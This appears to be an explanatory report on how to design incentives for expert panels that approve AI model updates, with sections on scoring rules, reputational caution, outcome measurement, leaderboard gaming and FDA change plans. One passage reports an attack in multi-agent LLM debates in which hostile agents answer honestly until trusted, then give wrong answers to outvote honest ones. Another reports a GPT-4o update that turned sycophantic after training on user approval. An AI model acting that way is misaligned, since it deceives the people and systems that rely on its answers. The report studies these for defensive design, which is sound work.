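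Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, found the first rule that keeps experts who think ahead exactly honest and still brings average regret to zero. Before each round, for every past event, the developer picks an expert at random and gives her a penalty point with a probability between 50% and 75%, depending on how wrong she was. It then follows the expert with the fewest points. A better forecast always lowers an expert's chance of a point, whatever happens in other rounds.

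The proof requires each expert to believe that rounds are independent. This is doubtful for model updates, which often build on each other, so an expert may learn a lot about the next version from a fault in the current one. The regret also grows roughly in proportion to √(Rn), which is already about 14 for ten experts and 20 updates.

### Why a good reputation can make an expert cautious

All these rules judge an expert in every round. But in a yes-or-no vote on one update, the developer may learn nothing about the update if it keeps the current model, so an expert can protect her reputation by voting against release. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025) studied an adviser in this position, who recommends either a safe option that leaves her reputation unchanged or a risky one whose success or failure everyone will see.

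Let G be the value to her of the reputation she gains from a success, L the value of what she loses from a failure, and b a bonus that she receives only for a success. She recommends the risky option if its chance of success is at least

L / (G + L + b).

Suppose 90% of the updates that a skilled expert recommends turn out well, against 60% for an unskilled one, and observers don't know which kind she is. The table measures G and L in percentage points of observers' belief that she is skilled:

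| Belief that she is skilled | After a success | After a failure | Chance of success she requires | With a bonus worth 3.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 6% | 66% | 56% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% | 75% | 68% |
| 90% | 93% | 69% | 87% | 75% |

Without a bonus, an expert recommends an update only if its chance of success is at least the success rate that observers expect from her. Recommending anything riskier would lower her reputation on average. An expert whom everyone trusts therefore turns down some updates with at least a 75% chance of success, while one whom few people trust recommends some with a lower chance.

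Reputation does not always have this effect. Lukyanov and Vlasova proved that the chance of success an expert requires rises with her reputation if a better reputation makes failure more damaging without making success valuable enough to compensate. At her current cutoff, any increase in G times the chance of success must be no larger than the increase in L times the chance of failure. The pattern can reverse if observers instead learn more from success when an expert is highly regarded. In a series of decisions, an unknown expert may also take risks early to build a record and become cautious once she has one.

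A success bonus makes every expert more willing to recommend the risky option. In the table, the bonus brings the most trusted expert to the 75% bar but pushes the other two below it, so the developer would have to offer different bonuses to different experts. Making approval harder to win would not help, because in the model the chance that an organisation acts on the advice does not affect when the expert recommends the risky option. A lower chance only means that fewer risky options go ahead and observers learn more slowly.

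The argument applies less well to a panel when the developer always releases one of the updates, or when a majority can overrule an expert who votes against release, because her opposition then counts toward her record too. But when rejected updates produce no results to judge, a developer that compares experts by the success rate of the updates they approve will mistake caution for skill and give more weight to the experts who approve least.

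*Reputation without a Control Group* (Lashkery and Lukyanov, 2026) describes a subtler way for an adviser to avoid judgement. The adviser proposes projects and warns that each may need unusually intensive work. If a team uses the standard method despite the warning, everyone learns whether the warning was right. The intensive method always succeeds, so using it reveals much less about the warning. Teams learn the standard method easily by watching their predecessors use it.

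In their numerical example, observers at first give the adviser a 31% chance of having high ability. A team uses the standard method and fails, which confirms the adviser's warning and raises that chance to 36%. The next team knows the standard method and would use it again, but the adviser withholds the project, although it is worth doing, and the practical knowledge is lost. The team after that finds the standard method slightly too expensive and chooses the intensive one. From then on, only about one project in a hundred produces evidence about the adviser's ability, and this lack of evidence protects an adviser of low ability for 500 projects on average.

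Lashkery and Lukyanov show that this can happen, but not that it is common. It also requires the adviser to control which projects go ahead. On a voting panel, only an expert with a large share of the weight could delay a good update to weaken later tests of her judgement, which is another reason to limit any one expert's weight.

### Naming the experts' interests

Observers judge a vote partly by what they know about the voter's interests. In *Anonymous Accountability*, Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026) considered a panel whose members vote under their own names and each have financial or other ties that favour one answer. After the vote, an auditor who knows these ties can keep them private, name each member's tie, or publish only how many members have ties favouring each answer.

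For a given set of votes, outsiders learn exactly as much about the right answer from the totals as from the full list of names. But members have a stronger reason to follow their evidence when the auditor publishes the totals. Suppose a large panel starts with almost every member voting with her interest. Compared with naming each member's tie, publishing nothing makes the career reward for voting against that interest on good evidence four times as large, and publishing the totals makes it five times as large.

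Naming members' ties does worst because observers excuse a member who votes in line with her known interest, so a wrong vote damages her reputation less. If observers know only the totals, they can tell that some members must have voted against their interests, and they give part of the credit to anyone who might have done so.

A developer could use this by publishing how many of its experts hold shares in the company without saying which ones. That would work only if outsiders couldn't find out which experts hold them, and many professional ties are public. The ratio also describes small departures from a panel whose members vote entirely according to their interests, and such voting can remain an equilibrium even when the totals are published.

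Experts who worry about their reputation may also stick to a first opinion after seeing new evidence against it. This matters if a panel holds a trial vote before the final one. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov, 2026) models two forecasters and finds that, before one revises her forecast, it can be best to tell her sometimes when her colleague agrees and never when the colleague disagrees. If she hears nothing, she suspects that the colleague disagreed and becomes more willing to change her mind. The gain over telling her everything is small, about three more correct decisions per thousand in one example.

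### Raters and AI agents

Developers already combine judgements from many people when they train models on human feedback. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied raters who misreport their preferences to pull the model towards their own tastes. If the developer simply averages their answers, it never identifies the most accurate rater, and its regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Hao and Duan adjust each rater's weight over time so that answering truthfully is the rater's best choice. Regret then grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, and their method did much better than existing ones in simulations.

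Square-root regret is far more useful for raters comparing responses than for an update panel. Raters may compare thousands of responses in the time it takes a developer to release one update, so their weights have time to settle. A developer could use the raters' records to choose panel members, but someone who is good at comparing single responses may not be good at predicting how a whole model will behave.

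AI agents can build up records just as quickly, and some may be hostile. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested reputation weights in debates where several language models answer the same question and then combine their answers. In some attacks, an agent answered honestly until it had a high reputation and then began giving wrong answers. If weights depend only on past results, a few such agents can outvote a larger number of honest ones.

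Zhang and colleagues' system also lowers an agent's weight for a question if its answer looks wrong or suspicious, and limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same underlying model. On a set of mathematics problems, the system was right 62% of the time under attack, compared with 54% for the best alternative. Without attacks, the results were mixed across tasks.

A human expert could follow the same plan by voting honestly for years and then using her weight to push through one update in which she has a large stake. With capped weights, one wrong vote would reduce her weight by only 5% at most. A developer could copy the remedy by asking each expert for her evidence along with her approval, and reducing her weight in that vote if the evidence does not hold up. The developer would then be judging the experts' arguments itself, taking back some of the authority it gave the panel.

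## Whether an update's outcome can be measured

Fees and changing weights both depend on judging whether the update the developer released was good. The blockchain model assumes that each winner proves either good or bad and that everyone agrees which. But an AI update can be better at mathematics and worse at comforting people, and some of its faults may take months to appear, so the developer may pay its experts based on a wrong verdict.

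Wrong verdicts also change how experts vote. With the fees that put the approval bar at 75%, suppose the developer's checks pass every good update but also pass half of the bad ones. An expert who thinks the winner has a 50% chance of being good then expects a favourable verdict 75% of the time, so her bar falls to 50%. If the checks pass three-quarters of the bad updates, she can approve every winner without losing money on average. If the checks fail every bad update but also fail 30% of the good ones, she should never approve anything, because even an update she is sure is good has only a 70% chance of a favourable verdict.

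A developer that knew these error rates could correct the fees. If its checks miss half of the bad updates, for instance, raising the penalty for a wrong approval from 2 to 6 restores the 75% bar. But to learn the error rates, it would need a more reliable verdict to compare with the first.

### Early numbers and later ones

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 had good test results at launch, but the company withdrew it within days. Part of the problem was that the training and the test shared a bias. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and its A/B test also used those ratings. A model trained to win approval would therefore be expected to do well on the test. Experts paid by outcome would have been rewarded for approving the update if they were paid on the Friday, but penalised if they were paid on the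 following Monday.

That verdict changed quickly because the fault was easy to notice. A model that slowly made some users dependent on it would be much harder to judge. OpenAI was already studying emotional reliance on its models but had not yet made this work part of its launch process.

Even a correct verdict on a whole update gives little information about its parts. OpenAI found cases where the memory feature made the sycophancy worse, but no evidence that it did so broadly. If experts were marked on the whole update, one who was right about memory and wrong about the new reward would get the same mark as one who was wrong about memory and right about the reward.

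No amount of data would settle every disagreement about whether an update succeeded. In its shorter post, OpenAI wrote that a single default personality can't capture every user's preference. If half of the users want a warmer model and half want a more reserved one, the developer has to decide whose preference to use as the measure of success.

An update's rank against rival models can change within hours. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by having users compare answers from two anonymous models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3 both reached first place on 4 March 2025. If experts had been paid for picking the top-ranked model, whether they were right that day would have depended on when the ranking was checked.

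A model's performance can also decline without any update, because the world changes. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, trained a model on Yelp reviews from January 2008 to predict reviewers' star ratings and did not update it afterward. Its average error rose from 0.85 stars to 1.15 by 2018. If the developer had defined success as an average error below one star, the model would have met that standard at first but no longer met it by 2018.

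### What the rejected updates would have done

Haghtalab and colleagues distinguish choices where the outcome of every option can be observed from those where only the chosen option's outcome can. Investors can follow the share price of a company they turned down, whereas engineers can't find out how an unbuilt prototype would have sold. AI updates fall between these cases, because the developer can run any test on the rejected version but can't learn what months of use by millions of people would have shown.

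This gap can badly distort an expert's record. Suppose a panel considers 100 updates one at a time, of which 50 are good, and releases 45 of the good ones and 10 of the bad ones. Compare two experts whose votes never decide the result. Vera judges good and bad updates correctly 80% of the time, and Karl approves everything:

| | Right about all 100 updates | Right about the 55 released |
|---|---|---|
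| Vera | 80% | 80% |
| Karl | 50% | 82% |

Karl's votes contain no information, but his record is better than Vera's because the panel has already removed most of the bad updates, on which he would have been wrong. The log-odds formula would give him a weight of 1.50 and Vera 1.39, although his weight should be zero.

The developer could catch Karl by looking at the bad releases separately, since he approved all ten and Vera only about two. But at five releases a year, it would take 11 years to accumulate ten bad ones. The five good updates that the panel rejected would never appear in anyone's record, so experts would get no credit for supporting them and no blame for stopping them. Caution would therefore be a safe way to protect a reputation, as Lukyanov and Vlasova's model of advisers predicts.

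### Who decides what counts as success

The developer has a stake in the verdict on its own updates. In the first example, update B won with the approval of Ines and Marek. If the developer calls B good, it owes them 9 units in fees and owes Ruth nothing. If it calls B bad, Ines and Marek forfeit 18 units and Ruth earns 3, so the developer gains 15 and is 24 units better off than if it had called B good. It may well prefer to pay and announce a success, though. Its verdict also decides whose weight goes up. If it counted growth in users as success, it would gradually give control of the panel to the experts who are best at predicting growth.

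With an outside measure such as Chatbot Arena, the developer would no longer judge the outcome itself, but it could train its model to score well. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They found little benefit on other tasks. Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a language model, so the result doesn't show what would happen on a leaderboard where people vote. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but a developer choosing a measure for its panel might well choose a fixed set of questions because it is cheaper.

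It would help to define success before the vote and to have someone outside the company apply the definition. The wording would still need care, because small differences in it can decide who gets paid.

### Approval that helps to bring about success

Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, simulated a network on which 1,500 researchers publish, read and assess each other's papers. A reader who endorses or criticises a paper stakes some of her reputation. Six months later, the system compares the paper's success with a forecast and either adds up to 30% of her stake to her reputation or takes away part of the stake. An endorsement also moves the paper up the ranking, so more people read it and cite or use it. Some simulated readers endorse papers at random, which should gain them no reputation.

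The table gives the average return on each assessment, as a percentage of the stake:

| What counts as a paper's success | Honest endorsers | Random endorsers | Honest critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total citations and uses | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Citations and uses beyond what its number of readers would predict | +1.3 | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| The same, counting readers from the assessor's own field if they have no ties to her | +1.9 | +1.7 | +1.1 |

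When the system counts totals, random endorsers do no worse than honest ones, because each endorsement helps bring about the success it predicts. Adjusting for the number of readers separates the two groups. Admitting readers from the assessor's own field then rewards random endorsement again, and Prost could not explain why. The differences in the first row are too small to mean much. Prost expects the effect to grow if endorsements increase a paper's visibility more than they did in these simulations, where each one counted for only as much as two favourable readers.

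Releasing an AI update does a lot to help it succeed, because it gains users, bug fixes and later versions built on it that the rejected candidates don't get. Total use would be an especially poor measure of success, since almost any model that ChatGPT offered by default would have hundreds of millions of users. Complaints per thousand conversations, compared with the previous version's rate, would be less affected by the release itself.

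In the simulation, about 98% of honest criticisms never got a verdict, compared with 51% of honest endorsements, because a criticised paper had on average 1.4 independent readers when its assessments came due and an endorsed paper had 79. This was mainly because few people read poor papers, whether or not they were criticised. When Prost stopped criticism from lowering a paper's ranking, 97% of criticisms still got no verdict. On an update panel, criticism has a more direct effect, because a warning that persuades the panel prevents the update's release, and nobody can then confirm that the warning was right.

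Prost also tried making everyone spend 15% of their reading on criticised papers. This lowered the share of criticisms without a verdict to 81% and made honest criticism worthwhile, but it took attention away from better work, and the correlation between researchers' rank and their true quality fell from 0.85 to 0.73. All these figures come from synthetic data with fixed behaviour, so they show how such a system can go wrong but not how often real ones do.

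### Which versions the panel sees

The developer also chooses which updates reach the ballot. With honest votes, B wins in the first example. But a developer that preferred A could leave B off the ballot, and A would then beat C by 5 to 3.

Adding near-copies of a favoured update to split its support would not work as well under approval voting as it would if each expert could name only one update. Suppose experts with 60% of the weight like a cautious version and the rest like a bolder one. If each expert could name only one, a near-copy of the cautious version might split its support into 30% each and let the bolder one win with 40%. Under approval voting, the same experts can approve both the cautious version and its near-copy, giving each 60%. Their support splits only if some of them approve just one of the two, as in the Burr dilemma.

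Near-copies do help a developer that tests many of them and shows the panel only the best result. Suppose the copies are all equally good, and luck moves each one's test score by about 10 points either way (one standard deviation). The best score then overstates the quality of the copy that earned it. The last column uses the test from the jury example, which a good update passes 90% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time. It shows how likely an update is to be good if the developer presents a copy that passed and says nothing about the others:

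| Near-copies tested | Points by which the best score overstates quality | Chance that the update shown is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 69% |
| 2 | 6 | 61% |
| 5 | 12 | 52% |
| 10 | 15 | 50% |

With ten copies, a pass is almost no evidence that the update is good, because at least one copy of a bad update would pass more than 99% of the time. An expert who doesn't know about the other nine would still put the chance at 69%.

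Testing many versions is still worthwhile when they differ in quality. If true quality varies as much as luck does, the highest-scoring of ten versions will score about 22 points above average, and about half of that lead will reflect better quality. The developer therefore gets a better model than it would by picking at random, though the panel will overestimate how good it is.

Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let companies test models privately and publish only the scores they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions there before releasing Llama 4. To see how much scores could differ by chance, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere,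 which competes on the leaderboard.

Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was noise, and that any developer may test as many versions as Arena has room for. The two sides disagree most about the size of the advantage. Using simulations, Singh and colleagues estimated it at around 100 points for ten versions in one passage and 50 points for twenty in another. Arena said these numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new users vote.

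The margins of error in the experiment were about 20 points either way. If these are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical versions would look about 20 points better than it is, which is much closer to Arena's figure. But four other models fell within a gap of 17 points, so even 11 points could change the order. The order matters because, according to Willison (2025) in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, investors now use these scores to judge billions of dollars of investment.

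If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena promised to mark the model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit each company to a set number of private versions at a time, such as three. A panel could similarly ask for the number of versions the developer tested, all their results, and a fresh test of the version on the ballot. The fresh test is probably the most useful, because it removes the exaggeration even if the developer hides how many versions it tried.

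### Approving updates by measurement

If an update's results are easy to measure, a developer may not need votes at all. Feng designed a method for medical software that learns from results how readily to approve updates. It works in rounds:

1. The manufacturer proposes an update, which joins a pool with all the earlier ones.
2. Several approval strategies, ranging from very cautious to very trusting, each decide how much to rely on each version in the pool.
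3. The system combines the strategies according to their current weights and makes its predictions.
4. It collects a new batch of cases with known outcomes, and multiplies each strategy's weight by e^(−λ × loss), where the loss measures that strategy's errors and λ sets how fast the system learns.

One strategy always declines to predict, which in a hospital means leaving the judgement to a doctor. Declining incurs a fixed loss, δ. If the other strategies lose more than this, the system shifts weight towards declining. Feng proved that the system's expected average loss can therefore stay below δ + ε, where ε is a margin chosen in advance. The proof holds even if the manufacturer designs its proposals to exploit past results, but it requires a limit on how quickly the patients or conditions change. The guarantee is fairly loose, since ε was 60% of δ in Feng's simulations.

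Those simulations covered four situations, including one in which conditions changed whenever a standard statistical test had approved an update. In all four, a version of the method with 12 strategies did at least as well as the best of four fixed strategies. Feng then used records of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients from 2009 to 2019 to predict deaths in hospital, with an update every three months. The original model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.1 over the decade, while the learning method kept average loss at about 0.08. Approving every update unchecked did slightly better, at 0.075, because the updates happened to be good, but Feng considers this too risky in practice.

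This method avoids most of the difficulties with rejected updates, because the system can run every version in the pool on the same patients' records and compare their predictions. But it needs the correct answer for every case it samples. Feng excludes software that predicts how much a treatment will help, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment.

When Feng was writing, the FDA did not let the algorithms in medical devices change after approval. It has since adopted a different kind of advance approval. Under final guidance of December 2024, manufacturers can make changes without applying again if the agency authorised them as part of the original application (Ropes & Gray, 2024). Under the current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer's plan should describe the changes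 it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and their possible effects. The guidance also explains which changes still need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Regulators elsewhere may follow, since an international forum of regulators has finalised principles for such plans (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

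Generative AI, which writes text or makes images, is harder to fit into such a plan. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) was still asking the public how it should evaluate these devices and monitor them after approval. The law firm Katten reports that the agency's discussion paper suggests a "competency assessment" modelled on doctors' training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. Manufacturers might also have to monitor the general-purpose model on which their own is built. After the paper came out, the trade publication MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way.

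Measurement therefore suits updates to models with a narrow task and a correct answer that is soon known, such as predicting a death in hospital or transcribing a recording. It works poorly for changes to a chatbot's personality, because there is no recorded fact to check a sycophantic answer against. Rare and severe harms are also hard to measure, because a developer needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure to be 95% sure that it happens in fewer than one in 10,000, and someone has to be able to recognise the failure. These updates still need expert judgement, and the verdict that decides the experts' pay will be partly a judgement too.

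### Staged release, trials and delayed payment

A developer can reduce the harm from a bad update by releasing it to a few users first. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it might add an "alpha" phase for users who volunteer to give feedback before launch. Volunteers may notice things that thumbs-up counts do not reflect, but they are probably more enthusiastic and more experienced than most users. A small release also does not help if the developer measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI did in its A/B test.

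Randomised trials of the runner-up would address more of the problem. The developer would release the winning update but give the runner-up to a small random group of users, then compare the two. With 160,000 users in each group, the developer could usually detect a rise in complaints from 1.0% to 1.1%. Each group would be only 0.03% of ChatGPT's users in April 2025. The result would then count against experts who had wrongly opposed the runner-up.

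Such trials would also remove the incentive that led three colleagues on Omar's panel to let update X win because opposing it paid well. If the developer tested both X and Y and paid for the votes on both, whichever won, each colleague would expect 1 for opposing X and 0.25 for her vote on Y, so she would have no reason to prefer X as the winner. With more than two candidates, experts could still try to influence which two enter the trial. The developer should also exclude any update that failed a safety test, so the trials would leave the most worrying rejections unexamined.

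Paying later gives faults more time to appear but discourages people from taking part. In a separate calculation by Prost, assessors who don't mind risk assess every paper they come across if locking up their stake costs nothing, and 75% of their criticisms are right. If it costs them 5% of the stake, they assess only 31% of papers, and more than 90% of their criticisms are right. Strongly risk-averse assessors take part about 11% of the time. A panel of ten might accept fewer votes if they were better, but at 11% participation it would often get only one vote.

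In the main simulation, half a year was also too short to reward people who recognised good work early. When the rest of the field took a year to appreciate a paper, 98% of the endorsements that came due before then got no verdict. If a developer waited a year instead, the verdict would concern a model several versions old, because at five updates a year each version stays in use for only about ten weeks. Nobody could separate that model's later effects from those of its successors. Weights would also lag, so an expert could approve five bad updates before the first one reduced her influence.
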